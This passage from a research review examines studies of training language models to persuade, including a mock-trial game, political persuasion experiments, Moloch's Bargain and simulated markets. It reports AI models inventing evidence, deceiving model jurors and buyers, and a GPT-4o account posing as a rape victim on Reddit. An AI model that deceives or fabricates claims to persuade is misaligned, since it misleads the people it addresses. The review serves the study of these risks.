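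Other fabrications do count as deception, since the models rejected some of them when asked. Claims that a model rejects under direct questioning but accepts while playing the prosecutor are harder to classify. After pages of argument, the model may be worse at comparing a claim with the evidence, or it may still be playing a prosecutor who stands by the case. The test also used only fabricated claims. Without a matching set of real evidence, the results can't show whether a model had become worse at telling real evidence from invented evidence or more likely to answer "true" to any question.

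The models' private reasoning gives mixed evidence on whether they planned their fabrications. Before the third round of the forgery case, the 8B model listed the kinds of exhibit that would remove any remaining doubt, including "a bank record or receipt", and then presented bank records, which looks like planning. In an assault case, the 4B model, whose prompt banned fabrication, noted that it would make no false claims. It then introduced an invented letter dated 1 November 1849, "just one week before the assault". The assault took place on 3 November, only two days after that date, so this fabrication looks more like carelessness than planning.

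Wei and colleagues trained the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but the models' use of misaligned tactics hardly changed. If the models had fabricated only because they didn't notice, this training should have helped.

### How far to trust the counts

All these counts come from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the same model that played the juror, which audited the arguments, this time with access to the evidence list. Doctoral students in natural language processing checked its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81. For the six most common tactics, agreement was 91% and kappa was 0.78.

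These results are good, but the check was limited. The students reviewed the auditor's verdicts instead of making their own, which tends to raise agreement. They judged only whether each tactic appeared, not how many claims were fabricated. And none of the 30 games came from a model trained on belief shift alone. Two of the four models sampled had no training, and the other two were trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics. The most important texts in the study therefore had no systematic human check, although an auditor is unlikely to miss a fabrication as obvious as a surveillance camera in a Victorian setting.

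A claim counts as a fabrication only if it introduces a specific new fact, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number, and doubtful cases don't count. But several false facts about one invented object count separately. The pub footage came with an entry at 8:17 p.m., nine minutes of silence and a return at 8:26 p.m., so it alone could count as three or four fabrications. Six claims per game might mean only two or three invented exhibits, and part of the increase could come from models adding more detail to each one.

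The same model served as juror and auditor. If it tends to find forceful writing convincing and also to label it coercive, belief and coercion will be correlated even if coercion has no effect on belief. The persuaders could also have learned quirks of this particular juror. To test for this, the researchers replaced the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from a different developer, and found a similar trade-off between persuasion and misaligned tactics. This test did not resolve the question about the auditor.

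The persuaders were also small by current standards. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern as the two smaller models, but Wei and colleagues say they don't know whether it holds for much larger ones. A stronger model might find better honest arguments and need to invent less, or it might invent things that are harder to catch. Size alone doesn't prevent the behaviour. Wei and colleagues cite a report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers in a simulated business. But that report concerns a finished model, so it can't show what training on a persuasiveness score would add.

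### Model jurors and human ones

The stubborn juror was told to discount circumstantial points almost entirely, yet the 4B model raised its belief from 0.10 to 0.59 on average before any training. One reason may be that the researchers also told the juror to be concise and not to reason out loud. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models as legal decision-makers, cites earlier findings that larger models and models that reason before answering are harder to persuade. Role also matters, as every model in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* became more resistant when it judged an argument as an outside observer instead of playing the person being persuaded.

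Cheng and colleagues examined how models revise their beliefs in the Old Bailey games. Under Bayes's rule, the order in which evidence arrives does not affect the final belief. All the models they tested convicted more often when the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first, even when instructed to follow the rule. A persuader could learn to exploit this without saying anything false.

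They also tried to make models imitate the ways in which people depart from Bayes's rule. One formula, proposed by the economist David Grether, adds two exponents:

odds of guilt afterwards = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

When both exponents equal 1, this is Bayes's rule. Suppose the juror starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and hears evidence that is 20 times more likely if the defendant is guilty. A Bayesian juror ends at 69%, while a juror with β = 0.5, who under-reacts to evidence, ends at 33%. Large models could follow such formulas reasonably well from a prompt, but small ones could not.

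When Cheng and colleagues fitted the formula to real Old Bailey court sessions and gave the results to seven models, the models' verdicts matched the historical ones in 55% to 80% of cases. With simpler descriptions of a judge's character, they matched in 57% to 80%. Even the upper figure is modest, since a juror that convicted everyone would also match many of the real verdicts. Matching a final verdict is also easier than matching how a person's belief shifts in response to the same arguments. People in the study checked the evidence ratings but did not play the juror.

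Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded people's beliefs after each message from a persuasive model. Participants fell into two groups. In one, beliefs shifted by an average of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, they shifted by about 0.44, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved part of the way back. Ordinary prompted models didn't reproduce these patterns well. An AI judge scored how human the belief changes looked, giving real people 80 out of 100, a prompted model about 65, and a simulator that tracked a network of related beliefs 81. The choice of simulator also changed which persuader performed best. The topics were everyday opinions, such as whether social media makes people stupid, so the comparison with a jury is loose.

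Different types of argument may also work on human and model jurors. Moore and colleagues found that appeals to authority were associated with smaller belief shifts in people, both in their own data and in 750 debates from an earlier study. Models, by contrast, give too much weight to signs of credibility. An invented forensic examiner, like the one the 8B model added to the forgery case, might therefore sway a model juror more than a human one.

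*Persuade Me if You Can* (2025), which has models try to persuade each other, provides some evidence on the other side, reporting that its automated measurements agree with human assessments. But the two can agree on which arguments are persuasive overall while individual receivers still differ greatly in what moves them and how far.

The game also has no defence lawyer, so the model juror hears only the prosecutor. In the real trial of George Gowens, the defence lawyer got one of the prosecution's own witnesses to agree that Ann Griffiths had thrown a piece of brick at Gowens's head. A police officer then testified that she had been drunk, and the court acquitted Gowens before hearing the last two defence witnesses. The results therefore apply best when the receiver trusts the persuader and can't check its claims, as in some sales calls but few criminal trials. Even then, the direction of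 the effect is more credible than its size, because three short speeches probably wouldn't move a person from 10% to 96%.

The jurors a persuader trains against also affect what it learns. Cheng and colleagues trained persuaders on belief shift in the same trials, some against a purely Bayesian juror and some against a mixture of jurors with different biases. They then tested both on jurors whose parameters came from the real court sessions. The persuader based on Llama-3.1-8B shifted belief by an average of 0.26 after training on Bayesian jurors and 0.44 after training on the mixture. One based on Mistral-7B did slightly worse after training on the mixture, with an average shift of 0.39 compared with 0.42. Based on case studies, they suggest that mixed training taught the models to stress causal links, anticipate counterarguments and handle weak evidence more carefully, all of which an honest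 prosecutor could do.

In some uses, the receiver really will be a model. Wei and colleagues are partly concerned with AI agents that run companies and negotiate with each other, and for those agents the model juror's credulity is a weakness in its own right. Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) describe that weakness in *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*. *Persuade Me if You Can* found that models also differ widely in how well they resist misinformation, so a made-up claim that convinces one company's purchasing agent may fail with another's.

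## Training for political persuasion

People may react to persuasion training differently from model jurors. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used only human participants. In three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

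An automatic fact-checker rated 466,769 claims from these conversations, and 81% counted as accurate. Unlike the prosecutor, a political persuader has no closed list of evidence, so these ratings can show whether a claim is true but not whether the model made it up.

### Picking the reply with the highest predicted effect

The reward model that chose each reply from 12 or 20 candidates was a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers tested it on two open models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B. Some participants talked with a model that used the reward model, some with one fine-tuned on successful dialogues, some with one that had both treatments, and some with one that had neither. The researchers also compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The changes below are in percentage points.

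| Comparison | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, with and without the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Open models, with and without fine-tuning on successful dialogues | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version against August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model increased persuasion by about a third, from a baseline of 7.3 points. It raised the 8B model from roughly 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. The loss of accuracy was small, and a very weak correlation (r) between a reply's reward score and its accuracy would be enough to produce it. With 12 candidate replies, the selection formula gives a change in accuracy of 1.63 × r standard deviations. If the share of accurate claims had a standard deviation of 20 points among the candidates, r would be about −0.07. The negative sign is still informative, because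 the reward model compared replies to the same prompt.

Fine-tuning on successful dialogues made the models more accurate, despite the risk that they would copy falsehoods. One possible reason is that the dialogues came partly from the older GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the small Llama model. The Llama models may have learned better patterns from its responses, whether or not those patterns were persuasive.

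The two methods showed no significant interaction in their effects on persuasion. If their effects on accuracy are also additive, an open model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive and about 2.7 points more accurate than one with neither, even though selecting for persuasion would still reduce accuracy somewhat.

On models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the reward model added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from.

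The largest loss of accuracy in the table, between two versions of GPT-4o, is also the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained them and nothing shows that it used a persuasiveness score. The comparison therefore shows that a model can become more persuasive and less accurate at the same time, but not that pursuing persuasion caused the loss of accuracy. Testing both versions in the same experiment makes them easier to compare, because accuracy varied a lot between experiments. When prompted to use facts and evidence, GPT-4.5 was 56% accurate in the second experiment and 72% in the third. However, the professional fact-checkers who validated the automatic ratings saw only messages from the older GPT-4o.

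The researchers found that, among open models with identical chat training, larger models were both more persuasive and reliably more accurate. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build the model was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion.

### How many false claims a listener hears

The researchers estimated how persuasive a campaign could be if it chose every setting to maximise persuasion. They predicted the impact of each combination of model, prompt, personalisation and training, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations shifted participants' views by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. The average shift was 26.1 points among participants who had disagreed at the start.

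The 500 conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. That comes to about 6.8 false claims per conversation. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%, or about 0.9 false claims. (A preprint from July 2025 gave slightly different figures for the most persuasive conversations, 22.1 claims and 29.7%.)

Both the number of claims and the error rate contributed to the increase in false claims. At the usual error rate, 22.5 claims would have included 3.6 false ones, and the higher rate accounts for the other 3.2. Accurate claims also more than tripled, from about 4.7 to about 15.8, while false ones increased more than sevenfold. Whether a participant ends up better informed depends partly on whether they can tell true claims from false ones, and on what the model left out.

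### Whether the false claims did the persuading

The false claims might have made these conversations persuasive, or they might have been a by-product of whatever did. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the by-product explanation and think information density persuaded people.

The main evidence comes from eight randomly assigned prompts. One had the model tell stories, another had it appeal to the listener's moral values, and another had it draw out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective prompt told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be persuasive. Prompts that led to more claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77, though this estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with a further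 0.30 points of persuasion. The prompts also changed other things about the model's replies, so the 0.30 points may include the effect of a more serious tone, for example.

At 0.30 points per claim, the 16.9 additional claims in the most persuasive conversations, compared with the average, would account for 5.1 of the 6.5 points gained. But in the open models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at the same rate would be worth 0.35 points, about 15% of the gain it produced. Unless each claim has a much larger effect in conversations with few claims, the reward model was mostly selecting for something other than the number of claims.

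The researchers also predicted the attitude change in each condition from both the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. When they held the total fixed, more inaccurate claims never went with significantly more persuasion.

The result means that false claims persuade as much as true ones, not that they have no effect. Suppose every claim adds 0.30 points, whether true or false. A persuader who makes five true claims gains 1.5 points, and still gains 1.5 if one of them is replaced with a falsehood. But keeping all five and adding a false sixth raises the gain to 1.8. A persuasiveness score would therefore reward a model for making false claims once it had run out of true ones.

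Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the question directly by telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, but the change was not significant.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the instruction barely changed what the model did. If the model made ten claims per conversation, it told one extra falsehood in every four conversations. Even if each false claim added a full point more than a true one, over three times the estimated effect of an ordinary claim, the arm would have gained only a quarter of a point. That gain falls within the 95% interval implied by the reported p-value, roughly −1.7 to +0.3. The experiment can rule out a large benefit from giving this model permission to lie, but it provides little evidence about how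 persuasive a well-chosen lie would be.

### When reliable facts run out

Even if true and false claims are equally persuasive, more persuasive messages could contain a larger share of false ones because they make more claims and their writers run out of reliable facts. The pitch writer, for example, had three real selling points and room for six.

The newer GPT-4o offers a way to check this within a single model. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. If we round these counts to 25 and 10, the facts-and-evidence prompt raised the number of false claims per conversation from 2.2 to 9.5. About 7.3 of the 15 extra claims were therefore false, or nearly 50%, compared with 22% of the first ten. We would expect this if the model used its most reliable material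 first.

But other explanations fit these numbers too. A prompt that asks for evidence may lead a model to write "cut waiting times by 37%" where it would otherwise have written "cut waiting times", and an exact figure is easier to get wrong. A limited supply of facts also can't be the only cause, because GPT-4.5 is far larger than GPT-3.5 and presumably stores more facts, yet its share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher.

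An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning the number of claims, so that the same model argues the same position with 5, 10 or 25 of them. If the model runs out of facts, accuracy should fall as the number of claims rises, even when the claims are equally specific. Accuracy should also fall over the course of a conversation, and sooner on obscure issues than on famous ones. The most convincing test would give the model a large store of verified facts. If accuracy then stayed high until the model had used them all, a shortage of facts would be the likely cause. If accuracy fell while good facts were still available, something about persuasive writing itself would have to be responsible.

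### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, who type much more slowly. The study covered 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers told the models to use facts and evidence but did not train them to persuade, so the results are more about what makes a conversation persuasive than about the effects of training.

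The strongest human group in the first experiment consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models beat them by 4.6 points. In another experiment, the models beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

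The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. In a second experiment, the researchers limited some models to the debaters' length and speed, which reduced their claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. 43 of the debaters also returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The unrestricted models still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted models only tied with them.

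The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it's not possible to tell from the tie alone which of them matters. Receivers' ratings suggest that information does. When the researchers restricted the models, ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned fell by almost 12 points out of 100, about twice as much as ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. In a statistical model that included both the number of words and the number of claims, the number of claims was also more closely associated with persuasion.

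The coached debaters' persuasiveness is harder to explain by the number of claims they made. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. Yet they were as persuasive as restricted models that made about 12. Human experts may therefore have persuaded people more with each claim, or relied on something other than claims. When the researchers compared humans with AI models, including the restricted ones, at the same number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, a difference just short of statistical significance.

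Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less so, which means a model doesn't need a particular error rate to persuade better than experts. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With only 13 groups, that difference could be partly chance, but it fits the finding that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, as the 2025 results also implied.

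Receivers hardly noticed the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with receivers' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also associated with feeling that one had learned a lot, as strongly as accurate claims were. In terms of the earlier formula, the chance of detection was probably low enough to make false claims worthwhile for the persuader. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons that they can inspect and reject. Receivers in these conversations were free to reject the reasons they got, but they seem to have been poor at inspecting them, at least when messages could be up to 300 words long.

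### Outside the laboratory

Participants in both studies were paid to pay attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and argues that its results don't carry over to ordinary life. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations reached much of a real audience.

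Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion for Forethought, a research organisation. Linch places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional when persuasion includes skills such as building relationships and capturing attention as well as argument. In making this estimate, Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

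But the election results are weak evidence of how persuasive AI is in conversation. An ad can't answer objections, and in the 2025 study a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads.

The text-message campaign is a closer comparison, and its results are compatible with a large effect per conversation. Suppose every voter who replied shifted by 10 points, roughly as much as the participants in the experiments. With a reply rate of 1.7%, the average shift among all the voters contacted would be 0.17 points, too small for a poll to detect. The low reply rate means that the chatbot reached few people, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the chatbot was with those it reached. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that how many people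 see a message usually varies much more than how persuasive it is.

Effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study with debaters and canvassers, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The same researchers tried to get closer to real behaviour by letting receivers donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Linch objects that we may not learn much about ordinary giving from decisions about fractions of a pound. The effect had also disappeared when receivers made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

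Linch gives one example that points the other way. Researchers in Zurich covertly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Its accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's written arguments on similar topics, it reached about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so the gap doesn't show how much laboratories underestimate persuasion. On Reddit, the model posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Fact-checking its claims about policy wouldn't catch such lies, and a personal story may persuade partly because nobody can check it.

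## Training on simulated customers, voters and social media users

A business that trains a persuasive model usually wants to beat its rivals. El and Zou reflected this aim by adding a message to their training data only if an audience chose it over another. Their three tasks were writing sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

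El and Zou used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the persuaders and instructed them to win customers, votes or likes while staying faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. The two biographies that El and Zou print are of film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from *Galaxy Quest*, so the audience was not a representative sample of shoppers or voters.

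El and Zou trained each persuader in two ways. The first, rejection fine-tuning, trained it on the winning messages and the private reasoning behind them. The second, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict what each of the 20 characters had said about the competing messages. Unlike a vote, a comment can show which part of a pitch worked.

### How the wording changed

Before training, the pitch for the watch case did not mention a material. After rejection fine-tuning, it mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it included the invented silicone. In the elections task, the line about the "radical progressive left" appeared after both kinds of training. One news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, the post after rejection fine-tuning gave 78, and the post after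 text feedback gave 80.

Most messages had no such problem. El and Zou had GPT-4o check every test message with yes-or-no questions. The resulting rates are below, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Problem and model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
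| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Disinformation in elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populism in elections, Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| Populism in elections, Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation on social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
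| Disinformation on social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media, Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media, Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

By El and Zou's count, problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception is disinformation in Llama's posts.

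The labels are broader than the questions used to assign them. A message counts as "disinformation" if it contains a number that its source doesn't, so a correct figure the model remembered would count, but an invented quotation would not. A speech is labelled populist if it uses charged phrases such as "the system is broken". This bears more on fairness to the opposing side than on accuracy. The speech isn't compared with the candidate's biography, so it could be labelled populist for repeating the candidate's own slogans.

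### The figures in the abstract

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs each gain in persuasion with an increase in harm, but two of its three pairs combine results from different models or training methods.

- For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from Llama with text feedback, which gained 5.9.
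- For elections, it pairs a 4.9% gain with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain comes from Llama with text feedback. Both harms come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.4.
- For social media, all three figures (a 7.5% gain, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour) come from Qwen with text feedback.

The mismatches don't always exaggerate the harm. Speeches by Llama trained with text feedback contained 26% more disinformation, though only 8% more populism. El and Zou kept the same pairs of figures in the abstract for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference.

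The 6.3 reported as an "increase in sales" is an excess win rate. The trained model's pitches won 56.3% of contests against the untrained model's, 6.3 points above the 50% that would be a tie. Each simulated customer had to buy one of two products, so the total number of purchases could not change.

Gains and harms are therefore on different scales. The gains are percentage points above 50%, while the harms are relative changes from rates that often start near 1%. El and Zou describe the harms as disproportionate to the gains. For Llama's sales pitches after text feedback, that impression comes almost entirely from the choice of scale. The gain was 5.9 points and misrepresentation rose by 0.3 points, which are relative increases of 12% and 14%. For Qwen's social media posts, the harm was disproportionate even in relative terms, with 189% more disinformation for a gain of 15%.

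### How many messages changed

Each percentage in the table is based on 1,024 messages, so the 57% increase in Qwen's misrepresentation is an increase from about 9 pitches to about 15. At rates this low, the standard error of the difference is about five pitches, so two batches of 1,024 pitches from the same model would often differ by about that many. The 14% increase for Llama's pitches is an increase of three pitches.

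The only increases in the table larger than two standard errors are the two for disinformation in Qwen's posts. After text feedback, the number of flagged posts rose from 17 to 49, an increase of four standard errors. The decrease in Llama's posts, from about 80 to 57, is right at two standard errors. These calculations treat the batches before and after training as independent, and an item-by-item comparison might be somewhat more sensitive.

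El and Zou report standard deviations across three runs of GPT-4o's check. These measure how consistently GPT-4o labels messages, not how much the results would change with other products or another round of training.

Their second experiment gives a better idea of how much the rates vary by chance. Its audience consisted of demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city) instead of biographies, and they measured the untrained models again. The instructions to those models didn't mention the audience, so their rates should have been about the same both times. But the rate of disinformation in Qwen's posts was 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, which is 63% higher. Llama's rates were 7.78% and 5.86%. After training with text feedback, they were 5.53% and 5.66%, so most of Llama's apparent improvement in the first experiment may come from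 an unusually high starting figure.

Some harms increased with both audiences, while others did not. With the two training methods counted separately, problems increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience and 13 of 20 with the second. Encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly on average with the second audience. After rejection fine-tuning, disinformation in Qwen's posts more than doubled with the first audience but fell by 12% with the second. Text feedback, however, again brought Qwen's posts to 4.79% disinformation, well above either starting figure. Populism increased in all eight comparisons across the two audiences, by 6% to 25%. Misrepresentation in sales also increased in all eight, although the increases ranged from about one pitch to 12.

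The most convincing results are therefore that text feedback made Qwen add unsupported numbers to its posts, and that training on voters' choices made speeches somewhat more populist. There is also weak evidence that training made sales pitches more deceptive. The study by Wei and colleagues is much stronger evidence that persuasion training can make a model invent facts. It is also the closest thing to a replication, since its house-viewing test is a sales task too. One possible reason for its larger effect is that Wei and colleagues trained for 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while El and Zou went through their training data once.

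### A test with human shoppers

El and Zou also checked whether people preferred the trained model's pitches. They showed pairs of pitches for 49 products to 38 people who passed attention checks, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% rate among simulated customers.

The result suggests that simulated shoppers can be a reasonable guide to which pitches people like. El and Zou calculated a p-value of 0.00016 by treating all 925 choices as independent. But the choices came from only 38 people and 49 products, so the real uncertainty is greater.

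The test did not measure whether people prefer misleading pitches. At a rate of 2.6%, we would expect only about one of the trained model's 49 pitches to misrepresent its product, and people's choices about one pitch can't explain much of the overall preference. The test also did not cover Qwen, rejection fine-tuning or the other two tasks. Nobody in it bought anything or later found out what the product was like.

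The same calculation applies to the simulated audience. If every flagged pitch from the trained Llama had won all its contests instead of half, that would explain only 1.3 of the 5.9 points gained. For Qwen's posts, disinformation could explain at most 2.4 of 7.5 points. So most of the improvement in these two tasks came from messages that GPT-4o did not flag. El and Zou report that harm and performance were strongly correlated in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only three versions of a model, one untrained and two trained. The word "bargain" implies that the gain required the harm, but in sales particularly, a developer could probably have discarded the flagged pitches and kept most of the gain.

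### Why honest sellers might lose

The paper's title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which describes competitions that force everyone to give up something they all value. El and Zou think that markets could force companies to give up honesty in this way. A company that trains its model on customers' choices gets the extra sales, while the public suffers most of the harm from deception. Training also takes little computing power, at one or two hours on a single processor per model.

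*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which a seller earns $4 on a good product honestly described, $1 on a poor product honestly described, and $6 on a poor product described as good. The buyer of the misdescribed product loses $4. If buyers can't tell the difference before they pay, the dishonest seller makes $2 more per sale than an honest seller of good products, and can spend the extra money on advertising. Honest sellers then have to copy the deception or lose customers, even if every seller would prefer a market without it.

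*Moloch's Bargain* doesn't test this argument. During training, the two competing pitches came from the same model and described the same product, so no honest rival lost business. A monopolist who trained on customers' preferences would have got the same result. Competition does, however, give companies a reason to adopt such training and keep using it.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing it in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. They had models write listings for products from real brand catalogues, showing each model only some of a product's attributes. Models seldom invented attributes for distinctive products, but often did when rivals sold nearly the same thing. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of what they added was invented, despite an instruction to be honest. Other models, acting as buyers, chose a listing with one invented feature over an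 honest one at least 80% of the time.

No one had trained these merchants to persuade. Some of the pressure came from prompts that told them to win at all costs or to match their rivals' claims, so the study shows how models respond to a description of competition. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) used instructions that neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, and the researchers classified 12.6% of the 2,583 emails they examined between the models as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock. How well a model ran a business on its own did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails.

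The usual reply to the competition argument is that deception eventually hurts sellers, because customers return products and leave bad reviews, and US law prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. El and Zou accept part of this, noting that real users could recognise and punish invented claims.

Reputation restrains sellers less when they plan to leave the market. Lei and colleagues simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, when bad ratings no longer mattered. Lei and colleagues also cite research on eBay, where negative feedback on sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

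Sellers could then stake $8 on a claim of good quality, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake if it was false. A seller caught cheating loses $2 instead of earning $6. If buyers challenge a fraction c of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8c dollars on average, which is less than the $4 earned by selling honestly when c is above 25%. In five runs of each market, sales of misdescribed products fell from an average of 45.8 out of 357 to 14.0 out of 462, and sellers' total profit rose by about a third.

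The size of this effect depends on the set-up. In later runs where sellers could exchange messages, there were fewer than ten misdescribed sales even with reputation alone. When those messages described a price war, stakes made little difference (8.0 sales compared with 9.8).

A penalty also has to change how the seller's model behaves. Yang and colleagues lowered merchants' ratings when customers complained, which reduced the merchants' sales but by itself hardly changed the share of attributes they invented. The merchants invented less only when the researchers also told the model, in a note after each drop, to reconsider what might have hurt its reputation and sales. A persistent version of the note reduced that share by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had invented most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from lost customers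 unless someone puts the loss into its prompt or its training score. The lower ratings still helped buyers, since fewer of them bought from dishonest merchants.

Companies that provide models can also refuse to train them on certain data. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election data but accepted the sales and social media data.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

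Businesses were using customers' responses to train models that write ads before chatbots became popular. The 2023 survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* describes reinforcement learning on advertising performance as widely used. One project it covers trained a model to rewrite ads, using pairs of ads whose click rates differed by more than 10%.

Meta has tested such a model on a large scale. Advertisers on Facebook can enter their own text and get variations from a language model. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version called AdLlama, based on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 Chat. To train its reward model, they collected about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that were identical except for their main text, and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred. On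 new pairs, the reward model picked the ad with the higher click rate only about 57% of the time. They then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored higher, with penalties for long text and for drifting from the starting model.

For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 US advertisers randomly received either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13% for this relative increase. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

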